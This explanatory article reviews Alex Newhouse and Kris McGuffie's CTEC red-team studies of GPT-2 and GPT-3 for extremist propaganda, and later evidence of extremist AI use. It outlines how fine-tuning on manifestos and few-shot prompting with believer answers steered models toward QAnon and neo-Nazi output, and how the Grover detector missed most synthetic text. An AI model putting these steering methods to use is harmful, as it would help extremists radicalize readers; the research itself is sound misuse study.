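# Alex Newhouse on extremist misuse of language models and the risk of radicalization

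## Who is Alex Newhouse, and what did his team find when it tested GPT-2?

Alex Newhouse is a political scientist who studies online extremism and political violence. He is known in AI research for two early tests of whether extremists could use language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and so can write text of their own. He did both at the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC), part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California. The first, in 2019, was of OpenAI's GPT-2, and the second, reported in a 2020 paper with Kris McGuffie, was of its successor, GPT-3. Newhouse is now a doctoral candidate at the University of Colorado Boulder.

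The dates of Newhouse's early career come from his online CV. He earned a bachelor's degree in political science and English literature, with a minor in Russian, from Middlebury College in 2017, and a master's in nonproliferation and terrorism studies from the Middlebury Institute in December 2018. As a student, he was lead data analyst on a project that processed Islamic State documents. In the autumn of 2018 he helped launch CTEC under Jason Blazakis and built the center's first project funded by a technology company. He became CTEC's data analyst and research lead in January 2019, and for the first year he also worked at Sony, managing how PlayStation shared its data. His CV dates his promotion to deputy director to April 2021, while a biography on the Middlebury Institute's *Bloomberg Big Take Podcast* page gives 2020. Either way, he was research lead when the GPT-2 study appeared, less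 than a year after he finished his master's.

### GPT-2 and its staged release

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each next token, which may be a piece of a word), given the words before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

To write, the program picks a next word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model that had learned to do this from eight million web pages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects that came up often in the training data, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical or esoteric subjects.

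Extremist doctrine is esoteric in this sense, so the step that mattered for CTEC was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of texts until its output resembles them. OpenAI gave a harmless example: fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that a user could request a review by star rating and product category. The same method can be used on other kinds of text.

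In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model because it worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, spam, and abusive posts produced in bulk. It released a small version with 124 million parameters instead, followed by one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. OpenAI spaced out the releases to give people time to study each version before the next came out.

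Many researchers thought withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a teaching and research group, took the worry more seriously. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, Howard (2019) guessed that copying the model would cost roughly $100,000, so withholding it would delay others by at least a couple of months. He thought the delay would do little to stop the actor he feared most, a foreign state with money to spend on disinformation, and would keep the tool from small organizations that might build defenses. He ended up undecided. His argument leaves out violent movements with no state behind them. Such a group could not pay to train a model like GPT-2 from scratch but could perhaps adapt one that somebody else had released, so the release decision might matter a good deal.

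In August OpenAI named four research partners to study the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and the full version, which was still unreleased. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether anyone can still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. CTEC studied misuse by terrorists and extremists.

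### What CTEC did

Newhouse, Blazakis and McGuffie published their report, *The Industrialization of Terrorist Propaganda*, in October 2019. Its premise, according to the summary on CTEC's website, was that radical communities are among the earliest adopters of any new information technology, and that language models would probably become one of their main tools. The experiment could test whether the tool worked at all, but not whether this forecast was right.

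The team hypothesized that extremists would want synthetic text to recruit newcomers and to signal to people already inside the movement by showing command of its ideas and language. Signalling is probably harder for a machine. In a talk a few months later, which The Middlebury Campus' *Middlebury alums talk online extremism* reported, McGuffie described how extremists pack coded references to several ideologies into a short phrase that insiders read easily and outsiders can barely understand. A model that gets the references slightly wrong might still convince a newcomer but would have more trouble with a veteran.

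The team assembled four datasets, one each for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each dataset for 500 epochs, or complete passes through the data. McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) later reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that training on white supremacist manifestos took 10 to 12 hours on a modestly powered rented machine, which they had chosen to match the means of a group without a state sponsor. Half a day on a rented computer costs far less than Howard's $100,000, but it only covers adapting a model that someone else has already paid to create.

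The researchers then gave every model the same neutral opening phrase and let it continue. They fed each continuation back in as the next prompt until they had chained four generations into one longer text. They collected about 50 such texts from each model, or about 200 in all.

The neutral opening was a good choice because any ideology in the output must have come from the fine-tuning. If the prompt had been extremist, an extremist continuation would have shown only that GPT-2 follows its prompt, which everybody already knew. Chaining made the test harder, because a model that builds on its own output tends to drift further from human language as the text gets longer.

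### Measuring ideology by counting words

The team then evaluated how good the texts were as propaganda. It looked for ideological consistency, which it measured indirectly using two standard text analysis techniques.

One was tf-idf, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", a score for how characteristic a word is of a given document. In its basic form:

tf-idf = (the word's share of the document) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents that contain the word)

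For example, if there are four bodies of text, one per ideology, the word "people" probably occurs in all of them. Its second factor is then log(4 ÷ 4), which is zero, so its score is zero however common it is. A doctrinal term that occurs in only one of the four has a second factor of log 4, about 1.39, and if it is frequent there, it rises to the top of the list. Someone who knows the ideology can judge whether the words at the top are the ones to expect.

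The other technique was topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a set of unlabelled documents. Each group is a topic, and each document is represented as a mixture of topics. If the four fine-tuned models had learned four different ideologies, their outputs should fall into different topics, even though the texts weren't labelled by model.

On these measures, the fine-tuning mostly worked. The outputs generally used the vocabulary of their model's ideology, but some were inconsistent, and one topic did not separate clearly from the rest. McGuffie and Newhouse wrote in 2020 that the four models were "brittle", meaning that nobody could easily turn a white supremacist model into an Islamist one, and that the white supremacist model kept the tone and grammar of a manifesto whatever the prompt. A group that wanted forum banter or short posts would have had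 to collect new material and train a model again.

I think a match in vocabulary proves less than it seems to, because tf-idf and topic modeling, in their usual form, both ignore word order. If the words of a real manifesto were shuffled at random, the result would be gibberish, but its tf-idf scores would stay the same and a topic model would classify it the same way. A text can therefore pass both checks without containing an intelligible sentence. The measures can detect a model's failures, as they did here for some outputs, but a good score is weak evidence of success.

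The model may also have copied its training text, since five hundred passes through a small dataset can lead a model to repeat passages from it. Copied passages would score very well on both measures but would be nearly worthless to a propagandist, because he already has the originals and platforms can block known text much more easily than new text.

### The Grover test

The team wanted to know whether anyone could detect synthetic text if extremists flooded a forum with it. They ran their outputs through Grover, a detector from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that estimates whether a machine wrote a given text.

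Grover is a language model that generates fake news articles, and a second version detects them. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built the detector by running 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles through a copy of the model and training a small classifier on its internal state at the end of each article. The detector labelled 92 percent of articles correctly when Grover had written the fakes, compared with about 73 percent for the best rival detectors.

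They proposed an explanation based on how programs choose words. Programs that write text usually avoid very improbable words, because these tend to make a passage incoherent. A common method is to choose only from the most likely words, those that together make up, say, 96 percent of the probability. People don't follow this rule. If each word a person writes independently has a 96 percent chance of being in that group (a simplification), the chance that 100 words in a row will be is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or under 2 percent. The program's words are always in the group. A long text with no improbable words is therefore suspicious, but a detector can only notice this if it can identify which words the generator would have excluded, as Grover can for text that Grover generated.

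In the same paper, the detector's accuracy fell to around 50 percent, no better than chance, when it had seen only a few samples from the generator it was tested against. But a Grover detector trained on Grover's own articles recognized news written by the full-size GPT-2 with 96 percent accuracy, so CTEC had some reason to hope that the detector would work on its texts.

Grover classified most of the fine-tuned output as human writing, but it rarely mistook human texts for synthetic ones. It most likely missed the fine-tuned output because those texts differed from what it had been trained to detect. They were ideological tracts instead of news stories, and fine-tuning had changed the probabilities the generator assigned to words. OpenAI had reported in August that fine-tuning makes detectors less accurate.

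CTEC still saw some use in the result. A detector that rarely flags human writing can be informative even if it misses nearly all synthetic text, because an investigator does not need to catch every post. In a hypothetical example, 20 linked accounts publish 100 machine-written posts each, and the detector catches only 1 to 2 percent of them. It would flag 20 to 40 of the 2,000 posts. If it also wrongly flags one human post in 10,000, 20 ordinary accounts with the same output would produce 0.2 flags on average. That difference would be hard to attribute to chance, and a moderator would have good grounds to look at the whole group.

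The reasoning is sound, but only if false alarms are very rare. If the false alarm rate rose from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the innocent accounts would collect 20 flags, the same as the guilty ones at the lower detection rate. CTEC's sample was too small to distinguish between these two rates. Even a detector that made no mistakes on 100 human texts could, by the usual statistical standard, have a true error rate of up to 3 percent, which is higher than the detection rate the argument relies on. Establishing that false alarms are rare enough takes thousands of human texts.

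The method suits a set of accounts that already look connected for other reasons, such as posting times or shared links. On a whole platform, false alarms could far outnumber real finds. If 1,000 of a million posts were synthetic, a detector that caught 2 percent of them and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 human posts would find 20 real cases and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI had a similar problem in mind when it estimated in August that a deployed detector would need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. The best methods at the time reached the low to mid 90s.

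### The missing readers

The largest gap in the study is that no sample of readers judged the texts. Recruiting and signalling both depend on how readers respond, and word counts can't show whether a newcomer would find a text appealing or a committed member would take its author for a comrade. Cornell, another of OpenAI's partners, did use readers. In one group, 72 percent judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Those figures provide little evidence about manifestos, because the texts were news stories and a person had picked out the better samples along the way, as a real disinformation team would.

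The CTEC team knew this and planned to follow the report with a closer linguistic analysis of the texts and a survey of readers. Neither appears to have been published. The work seems to have continued for a while, since The Middlebury Campus reported in March 2020 that professors of linguistics and political science were involved in the project. But Newhouse's CV lists neither study, and the GPT-3 paper of September 2020 ends by recommending a survey on whether people believe synthetic extremist text, which suggests that the team had not completed its own. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, a later experiment with expert readers, claims to be the first rigorous evaluation of the question.

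In their 2020 paper, McGuffie and Newhouse wrote that their earlier investigation had found GPT-2 could produce "convincing" extremist manifestos. Their opinion carries some weight because they had read a great deal of such material, but they also built the models, and the 2019 measurements alone do not support that claim. The measurements do support a conclusion that was new and useful in 2019, that a small group with ordinary skills and a rented computer could make GPT-2 write at length in the vocabulary of a chosen ideology, and that the detector CTEC tried would miss most of the output.

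### OpenAI's decision and the 2020 talks

OpenAI released the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November 2019, and CTEC announced its report the same day. In the release note, OpenAI listed the CTEC result among its main findings, under the heading that GPT-2 "can be fine-tuned for misuse". It also repeated the more hopeful finding from the Grover test, that a detector with low accuracy can still give experts reasonable suspicion that an actor is using synthetic text.

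OpenAI released the full model despite this finding, which might have been a reason to hold it back. The company gave three other reasons for the release. Cornell's readers had given the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 of the version that was already public, so releasing it seemed to add little risk. Releasing the weights would also help people building detectors. And after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of spam and phishing, though it conceded that it could not be aware of every threat.

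I don't think CTEC's and OpenAI's findings contradict each other, because the two organizations were answering different questions. CTEC had shown that extremists could misuse GPT-2, and OpenAI was reporting that, as far as it could see, nobody had. By then the 774-million-parameter version had been public for about three months, which is some evidence that extremists were in no hurry to use it. But three months is a short trial, and successful misuse would have been hard to notice given how badly Grover did at detecting generated text.

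On February 20, 2020, Newhouse and McGuffie led an online seminar for CTEC on how AI and deepfakes would amplify terrorist propaganda. Around the same time, they gave a talk at Middlebury College titled "The Language of Terror". There McGuffie called for public and private policy on the problem and said that cultural and social norms mattered even more.

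## What did the 2020 GPT-3 study do, and how strong was its evidence?

OpenAI had released GPT-2 for download, but it kept GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters to GPT-2's 1.5 billion, on its own machines. From June 2020, approved users could access GPT-3 through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave misuse as one reason for the change, because a company can close a user's account but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. It listed radicalization among the uses that would lead it to close an account.

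CTEC got access to GPT-3 through a program for academics, which OpenAI had opened to only a few researchers while tens of thousands applied. Gizmodo Australia (2020) quoted Newhouse as saying he and Kris McGuffie had spent "the last few months" experimenting, and the center published their report on September 9. McGuffie was then CTEC's deputy director and Newhouse its digital research lead, according to a news roundup by the center's Anna Phillips. CREST's *Artificial intelligence and extremism*, a later article from a British security research center, describes the report as commissioned by OpenAI, but McGuffie and Newhouse credit the company only with providing access.

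As researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse could generate large amounts of text from any prompt. Ordinary customers had to pass a review before their product could go live, and OpenAI regarded products that offered this freedom as especially open to misuse. The study could therefore show what GPT-3 was able to write, but not whether an extremist with an ordinary account would have got the same text past OpenAI's reviewers.

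### Few-shot prompting

GPT-2 had needed 10 to 12 hours of fine-tuning, but with GPT-3 the researchers only had to put a few examples of the text they wanted into the prompt. AI researchers call this few-shot prompting, as opposed to zero-shot prompting, where the prompt contains the task but no examples.

Write θ for the model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes θ to some new θ′, and the user then samples from

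p_θ′(answer | question)

Few-shot prompting leaves θ alone and adds to the text that comes before the answer:

p_θ(answer | example 1, example 2, example 3, question)

When a prompt lists questions answered by a believer in some doctrine, the most likely continuation is another answer from the same believer. Without those examples, the effect disappears. The researchers had not trained anything, although Gizmodo Australia described a bot before and after training.

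Prompting also removed GPT-2's brittleness, since a new ideology now required only a new prompt. McGuffie and Newhouse estimated the speedup at "several magnitudes", which looks right for computing time, since ten hours is 36,000 seconds and GPT-3 answered in a few seconds. Running the model was still expensive, so a small group could use it only if its host gave them access.

Their main finding was that GPT-3 was significantly better than GPT-2 at generating extremist text. GPT-3 plainly took less effort to use. The comparison of quality is loose, because they fine-tuned GPT-2 but prompted GPT-3, and they reported neither word-count measures nor a detector test for GPT-3's output. The published GPT-3 samples are mostly about QAnon and the far right, a narrower range of ideologies than they covered in 2019.

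### Questions about extremist groups

The tests began with plain questions, without examples, about the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force; QAnon, a conspiracy theory that grew out of anonymous posts by a supposed government insider; and the Atomwaffen Division, an American neo-Nazi terrorist group.

The Wagner prompt produced a long dialogue that McGuffie and Newhouse call generally correct. The outline is accurate, since Dmitry Utkin did help found the group and it did fight in Syria for the Assad government, but some details are wrong. The dialogue places Utkin in the Russian parliament from 2016, although he was a career officer turned mercenary who never held a seat. It also dates Wagner's activity in Syria from 2013, a year before the group existed.

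McGuffie and Newhouse credit the Atomwaffen answers with "a high degree of accuracy", but two of the six contain plain errors. GPT-3 placed the group's founder, Brandon Russell, at Florida State University, but he studied at the University of South Florida. It also described James Mason, whose book Atomwaffen's members revere, as leader of the American Nazi Party. Mason joined that party at about 14 and never led it. When asked which author the group idolizes, GPT-3 answered Hitler, though anyone who knew the group would probably have said Mason.

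A newcomer would not notice any of this, but a committed member would probably catch the mistakes about Mason at once.

### The QAnon test

In the study's cleanest experiment, GPT-3 answered the same questions about QAnon twice. With no examples in the prompt, its answers were neutral, presenting the theory's claims as things QAnon had posted without endorsing them. When asked whether the person behind the posts was really a military intelligence official, GPT-3 answered that there was no evidence for it and that the clues were vague. When asked whether QAnon was anti-Semitic, it answered that QAnon had posted anti-Semitic comments.

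McGuffie and Newhouse then put three question-and-answer pairs ahead of their questions, with the answers a believer would give. GPT-3 now produced answers that called the poster a high-level insider, denied the anti-Semitism and stated the theory's claims as fact. When the researchers asked about narrower points of doctrine, its answers showed the same outlook on vaccines, which none of the three examples had mentioned.

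Only the examples differed between the two rounds, and the answers changed so uniformly that chance is a poor explanation. So a user with no technical skill could set the model's outlook in seconds. Newhouse and his coauthor also concluded that GPT-3 had combined its factual knowledge of the QAnon community with the community's worldview. The evidence for that is mixed. GPT-3 extended the worldview to vaccines, which supports the conclusion. But its first answer after the three examples copies a whole sentence from the last one, which requires no knowledge of QAnon. GPT-3 also described the doctrine differently in the two rounds. In the neutral round it wrote that, according to QAnon, John F. Kennedy Jr. had faked his death and gone into hiding, and in the biased round it wrote that the "Deep State" had murdered him. Believers have told both stories, so neither answer would necessarily expose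 the bot, but a model that had kept its facts and changed only its attitude would have given the same account both times.

### Forum threads, Russian comments and manifestos

The next test used Iron March, a neo-Nazi web forum that ran from 2011 to 2017 and from which Atomwaffen and several other violent groups emerged. A forum thread is harder to imitate than a list of answers because several people write it and the topic shifts. The researchers removed the formatting code and gave GPT-3 only part of a thread, since long threads exceeded the model's input limit. GPT-3 continued the conversation as several users who shared an ideology but had different viewpoints. It also wrote opening posts for new threads on topics that would have fitted the real forum. McGuffie and Newhouse note that the result depended on the "hyperparameters", settings that control, among other things, how often the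 model picks less likely words. They do not give the values, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

For the Russian test, the authors showed GPT-3 two real anti-Semitic comments in Russian, each under a short English description, and then gave it more English descriptions without comments. GPT-3 returned Russian comments with a similar slant, less grammatical than its English but understandable. An operator who knew no Russian could have produced propaganda this way but could not have recognized faulty output. One comment meant to explain who the enemy is never names one. The authors do not mention having a native speaker check the output.

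Finally, they returned to manifestos, the task they had given GPT-2. They prompted GPT-3 with the first paragraph of the 2019 El Paso gunman's manifesto, and it produced polemics in various styles. Besides white supremacists, the sample includes a "sovereign citizen", who denies that any government has authority over him, and an anarcho-primitivist, who wants to abolish modern technology. The authors judged GPT-3 "highly effective" at this task.

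Copying matters most here because extremists constantly repost famous manifestos, and some of those texts may have been in GPT-3's training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a standard way to measure memorization, which is to give a model the beginning of a text from its training data and check whether it completes the rest word for word. Prompting GPT-3 with the opening of a real manifesto is much the same procedure, but McGuffie and Newhouse don't report checking whether the output matched the original text.

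The risk of copied text was real for both GPT-2 and GPT-3. AIhub's *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021) presents research in which a team generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, selected 1,800 to which the model assigned abnormally high probability, and found verbatim training text in 604 of them. The team chose samples that looked suspicious, so the one-in-three rate does not apply to ordinary output. Willison's short note on the same research, *Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?*, points to a full page of a Harry Potter novel that GPT-3 reproduced. CTEC could easily have run a basic check. It already had the manifestos it had used to train GPT-2, and a search for long shared passages would have caught any copying from them.

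### How representative were the samples?

McGuffie and Newhouse took every published example from the first or second attempt at a prompt, so as not to pick only the best ones. This was a sensible rule, and it supports a rough calculation. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in two attempts is

1 − (1 − p)²

A model that succeeded one time in three would produce at least one good sample in two tries about 56 percent of the time. The paper has seven numbered samples, and the chance of such a model producing a good sample for all seven prompts is less than 2 percent. If the authors had fixed those prompts in advance, and if all seven outputs were good, a success rate as low as one in three would be hard to believe.

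They do not report fixing the prompts in advance. The rule limits how many attempts they could make at one prompt, but not how many prompts they could try and drop over several months. They give no success rate or scores, and "good" is their own judgment. The samples are solid evidence that a user could get such text from GPT-3 with little effort, but poor evidence of how often GPT-3 would produce it.

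### From text to radicalization

McGuffie and Newhouse use "radicalization" to mean the process by which people become increasingly committed to violent extremism. They take their fuller definition from a 2016 publication on militant Islamism by PET, the Danish Security and Intelligence Service. It describes a person in search of meaning who increasingly questions the existing order, moves toward a more extreme and often black-and-white worldview, forms an identity to match, takes personal responsibility for changing things, and expresses a will to use violence to do so.

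To judge GPT-3's output against this, they drew four criteria from research on online extremism:

- The content helps create a strong group identity, with several viewpoints inside a narrow ideological range.
- It looks like the activity of a large movement, whether or not one exists.
- It works in anonymous communities, where people take part more freely and have little to go on in judging who or what wrote a post.
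- It transmits knowledge and narratives regularly and consistently enough to influence how people think, feel and act.

PET's definition describes a change in a person, while the criteria describe content and its surroundings. This choice is defensible, since some scholars complain that radicalization research focuses too much on individual minds and neglects the groups around them. But most of the criteria are hard to test by reading samples. Anonymity depends on the message board rather than the text. Whether a movement looks large depends on how many accounts someone can run, and regular transmission would take a great many posts over weeks or months. The only criterion a reader can judge from the text is group identity with several viewpoints, which the Iron March threads do show.

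The criteria also explain why the authors feared synthetic forums more than single texts. They took manifestos seriously, since these spread easily, can carry instructions for violence and have inspired copycat attacks. But they thought people are generally recruited through social contact, or what feels like it. A newcomer to an extremist forum sees that others already hold the view, that more extreme posts get more attention and that dissent is unwelcome. Over time, violence can come to seem normal. Someone faking a forum by hand would have to write every participant's posts himself. With GPT-3, he could generate them all, edit them lightly and have a program post them, which could make a tiny movement look big.

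It is less clear how much this would add to what extremists can already do. They already have plenty of text, and anyone who wants authentic threads can copy them from the Iron March database, which leaked in full in 2019. GPT-3 did offer something new because, unlike old threads, it could answer a newcomer's question. Newhouse pointed to this ability when he said, according to Gizmodo Australia, that the technology made it extremely easy to build an "extreme, but emotionally compelling, chatbot". The QAnon test came closest to such a chatbot, but only the researchers talked to it.

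The study tested whether GPT-3 could write extremist text, but not the later steps by which that text might radicalize someone. An extremist must first get a model that will write the text, then post it where moderators leave it up. People must read the posts and find them persuasive, most likely because they think a human wrote them. The posts must then move those people further toward violence than the human-written material already around them would have.

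Better experiments would have helped with some of those steps, but nobody could have established the last one in 2020. *What does radicalisation look like?* (Muro, 2016) called violent radicalization "a much discussed but little understood process" and set out four different models of it. McGuffie and Newhouse likewise wrote that online radicalization "continues to resist precise characterization", including how far it contributes to terrorist acts, and that much of the research consists of case studies. They found wide agreement only that the internet plays a growing part.

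They also noted that extremists' distrust might make synthetic propaganda less effective. People who suspect everyone outside their circle may come to suspect synthetic text too, much as awareness of deepfakes has made viewers warier of video. The Iron March thread used in their test opens with a joke that it is a trap to collect users' internet addresses. But they warned that distrust could also help synthetic propaganda. When people believe that all mainstream media lie, "truth vacuums" open up, which a machine could fill by writing far more than any human can. They compared this with the historian Timothy Snyder's account of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which in his view succeeded partly by suggesting that every outlet lies and only RT admits it.

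A test with readers might have shown which effect was stronger. McGuffie and Newhouse recommended a survey covering several kinds of platform and a full evaluation of forums made up entirely of synthetic content.

### The forecast and the recommendations

McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's preventive measures "strong". OpenAI clearly did control who could use GPT-3 and for what. They cannot have meant that the model refused to write extremist text, because their paper contains many examples of it doing so. According to VentureBeat's *Cutting-edge language models can produce convincing misinformation if we don't stop them*, OpenAI was still experimenting with "toxicity filters" that September and hoped for one that would catch anti-Semitic text but allow neutral writing about Judaism.

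Their forecast was therefore about other people's models. They expected that if somebody built and released a copy of GPT-3 without safeguards, extremists would probably weaponize it successfully with little experimentation. The tests support the claim that little experimentation would be needed, since a few examples were enough. But the tests provide no evidence on whether extremists wanted such a tool or would prefer it to writing their own posts. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong because it has no date and doesn't define how much use would count as weaponization.

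The recommendations start with strong and consistent safeguards from the companies that create and distribute powerful models. This fits what the authors had seen at OpenAI, but it does little about a developer who chooses to use no safeguards, the case they feared most. The other four groups of measures matter more in that case because they do not depend on the developer's cooperation.

One proposal is for governments and civil society groups to run media campaigns and educational programs that teach ordinary users that synthetic text exists and how automated accounts spread it. Another is for platforms and civil society groups to detect synthetic text. The authors wanted developers to supply easy-to-use detectors with any language model open to the public. Their own experience with Grover in 2019 suggests that this would take a lot of work.

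They also wanted online communities to place more value on identified and verified sources, and mainstream platforms to tell users about the risks of synthetic content. These norms could make newcomers more careful before they reach an extremist forum, but the forum's members are unlikely to adopt them because anonymity is part of the attraction.

Finally, McGuffie and Newhouse proposed public advocacy for responsible and transparent use of language models, following the example of the campaigns over facial recognition. They suggested formal partnerships between AI research organizations and civil society groups because they feared that discussion of AI safety and ethics would otherwise stay within "niche and elite communities".

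## Have the warnings about GPT-3 held up?

The GPT-3 paper got attention quickly. McGuffie and Newhouse talked to *The Register* about it the week it came out, according to one of Phillips's news roundups for CTEC. In another, Phillips noted that Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory had used it in *The Atlantic* to illustrate how people could abuse a model that imitates many writing styles. VentureBeat cited it in a story about misinformation before that year's presidential election, which is a different problem from recruitment.

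Six months later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) used the paper twice in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a famous critique of large language models. They reprinted the beginning of GPT-3's dialogue about the Wagner Group as an example of text that seems coherent, and argued that the reader supplies the coherence because a language model has no intention to communicate. The passage includes the false claim about Utkin's seat in parliament, which reads just as smoothly as the true statements. Further on, they cited the paper to argue that extremists could fill recruitment boards with synthetic posts, so that a newcomer would feel surrounded by like-minded people. This argument repeats the 2020 forecast without adding evidence for it.

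Stéphane Baele, who studies extremist language, gave the paper its strongest endorsement. In a 2022 guide for CREST, he reviewed the published work on misuse, including a DeepMind report on six areas of language model risk. He found that only McGuffie and Newhouse had seriously considered extremist propaganda, though he misidentified their model as GPT-2. Researchers still cite the paper. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) list it first among a few studies that report worrying behavior by models around extremist ideas.

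Citations don't show that the paper changed a policy or a product. OpenAI adopted its rule against radicalization three months before the paper came out. Some later projects resemble the paper's recommendations, but their founders give other reasons for them. For example, the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against terrorist content online, has partnered with another organization to build a safety test for chatbots. In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain the project by pointing to recent attacks, above all the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026.

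### Could experts spot synthetic propaganda?

McGuffie and Newhouse judged the quality of GPT-3's output themselves. *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, published in 2025, was a survey experiment in which Baele, Elahe Naserian and Gabriel Katz asked academics to judge a model's output. They fine-tuned a language model on extremist writing and used it to write paragraphs in the style of Islamic State magazines and forum posts in the style of incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The academics had published peer-reviewed analyses of the kind of language they were judging.

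In the first of the experiment's two tasks, the experts had to separate Islamic State or incel texts from other texts, without knowing that a machine had written some of them. As Baele reported in the CREST guide, they attributed the fake Islamic State paragraphs to the Islamic State in 87 percent of their evaluations, and the genuine ones in 86 percent. In the second task, the researchers warned the experts about the synthetic texts, but the experts still did only slightly better than guessing and expressed little confidence in their answers.

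The second task is better evidence than the more striking 87 percent from the first. In the first task, the experts had to decide whether a paragraph came from the Islamic State or from somewhere else. They had no reason to look for machine-written text, so the high score shows only that the fakes had the right vocabulary, themes and tone, though this is still more than the word counts of 2019 could show. In the second task, the experts knew that some of the texts were synthetic and had reason to look for slips, but they mostly failed to find them.

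A human editor worked with the model on the fakes, however, because the team wanted to know what a realistic propaganda workshop could achieve. Baele wrote that the model produced a lot of "junk" that nobody would believe. Most of the rest became credible only after someone who knew the group's language had corrected small mistakes, such as places that did not fit together. Only a small minority of texts were highly credible as they stood. Longer texts needed more correction.

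He concluded that extremists could not mass-produce convincing prose "in one click" with an off-the-shelf model and would have to fine-tune one first. McGuffie and Newhouse had concluded that a few examples in a prompt were enough. They probably disagreed partly because they were applying different standards. A post on a neo-Nazi forum can be short, crude and a little incoherent without anyone noticing, whereas an Islamic State magazine follows strict theological conventions. Models have also improved greatly since 2022, and the share of junk in their output is surely much lower now.

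The survey therefore supports the paper's claim about credibility, but only for short texts that a knowledgeable person has checked. It does not measure whether those texts persuade anyone. A newcomer is unlikely to recognize a fake that specialists can't, but may still be unmoved by it, as most people are by genuine propaganda.

### What extremists have done with AI

The paper's other main claim was that extremists would take up the technology if they could get it. The first sizeable evidence came from Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative backed by the United Nations' counter-terrorism directorate. Its analysts reviewed 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. According to its *Terrorist Use of Generative AI*, extremists were mainly using the tools to assist and speed up human work. Because the review covered only AI-generated items, it can't show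 what share of propaganda was AI-generated.

David Wells, a former head of research at that UN directorate, thought the evidence justified only modest concern. In *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat?* (2024), he called the experiments "relatively limited" and cited a 2023 study of the British far right that had found no serious interest in using AI. Its members mostly complained that the models were "woke". Wells argued that a group's choice of a new tool depends on the tool's cost, complexity and fit with the group's ideology and habits, as well as on what it can do. After making content, the group must also store it and spread it on platforms that try to remove it. But he thought it realistic that supporters with little technical skill would one day flood the internet with AI propaganda of uneven quality.

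The history of the Islamic State since then fits his account fairly well. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, trace the group's first experiments with AI to around 2023, when young supporters began making propaganda images. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an AI-generated newsreader, and others argued over whether their religion allowed it. Later videos blurred the newsreader's face. In June 2025 an article in the magazine of the group's Afghan branch described using AI as a personal religious duty. The publishers soon retracted that ruling but not the rest of the article.

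One passage of the article was entirely AI-generated, according to the detection program Pangram. This is close to the 2020 paper's prediction that a terrorist group would publish synthetic text under its own name. The result was not very frightening. Broekaert and Clarke describe amateurish advice on chatbots and a companion piece, also seemingly machine-written, that suggests using AI to generate ideas for a modest fashion business.

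They conclude that AI makes the worst scenarios more severe but makes the likely ones, such as propaganda and attack planning, only moderately worse. They don't find this entirely reassuring, because small gains in efficiency can add up. They also argue that terrorists adopting a technology start with clumsy experiments and refine their methods before effective use rises sharply. If that is right, clumsy use today is weak evidence about the next few years. But the same argument could excuse any failed forecast for quite a while, so it would be more useful if they said when to expect the rise.

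The newest evidence comes from a report that the VOX-Pol Institute, a research network on online extremism, produced with the Christchurch Call Foundation. It compares Salafi-jihadists, the violent extreme right, incels and other violent misogynists, and networks devoted to nihilistic violence. All four use AI to make and edit images and video, but in different ways. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), a summary by two of its researchers, describes jihadist images of lions and horsemen that mostly avoid gore and human faces. Extreme-right users show mass murderers in cute or banal scenes, such as dancing or watching sport, and some of these images received thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok.

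The researchers conclude from this that safety tests will be misdirected if they start from a model's general capabilities, according to a summary by VOX-Pol (2026). They argue that evaluators should ask, with the help of specialists, how a particular group uses a particular tool. The criticism also applies to the GPT-3 study, which started from what the model could write. A researcher who had started in 2020 from what far-right users like to share would probably have paid more attention to jokes and pictures than to manifestos.

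McGuffie and Newhouse tested a text model, so they could hardly be expected to predict a wave of images. The wave may also partly reflect how much easier AI images are to recognize than synthetic text, as the 2019 detector test had already suggested. Broekaert and Clarke note that Islamic State supporters who translate text with chatbots often don't mention it, but interviews can reveal more. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, describes a Cambridge University project in which Boko Haram militants said of AI chatbots that they "use it a lot" to improve their operations (ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*).

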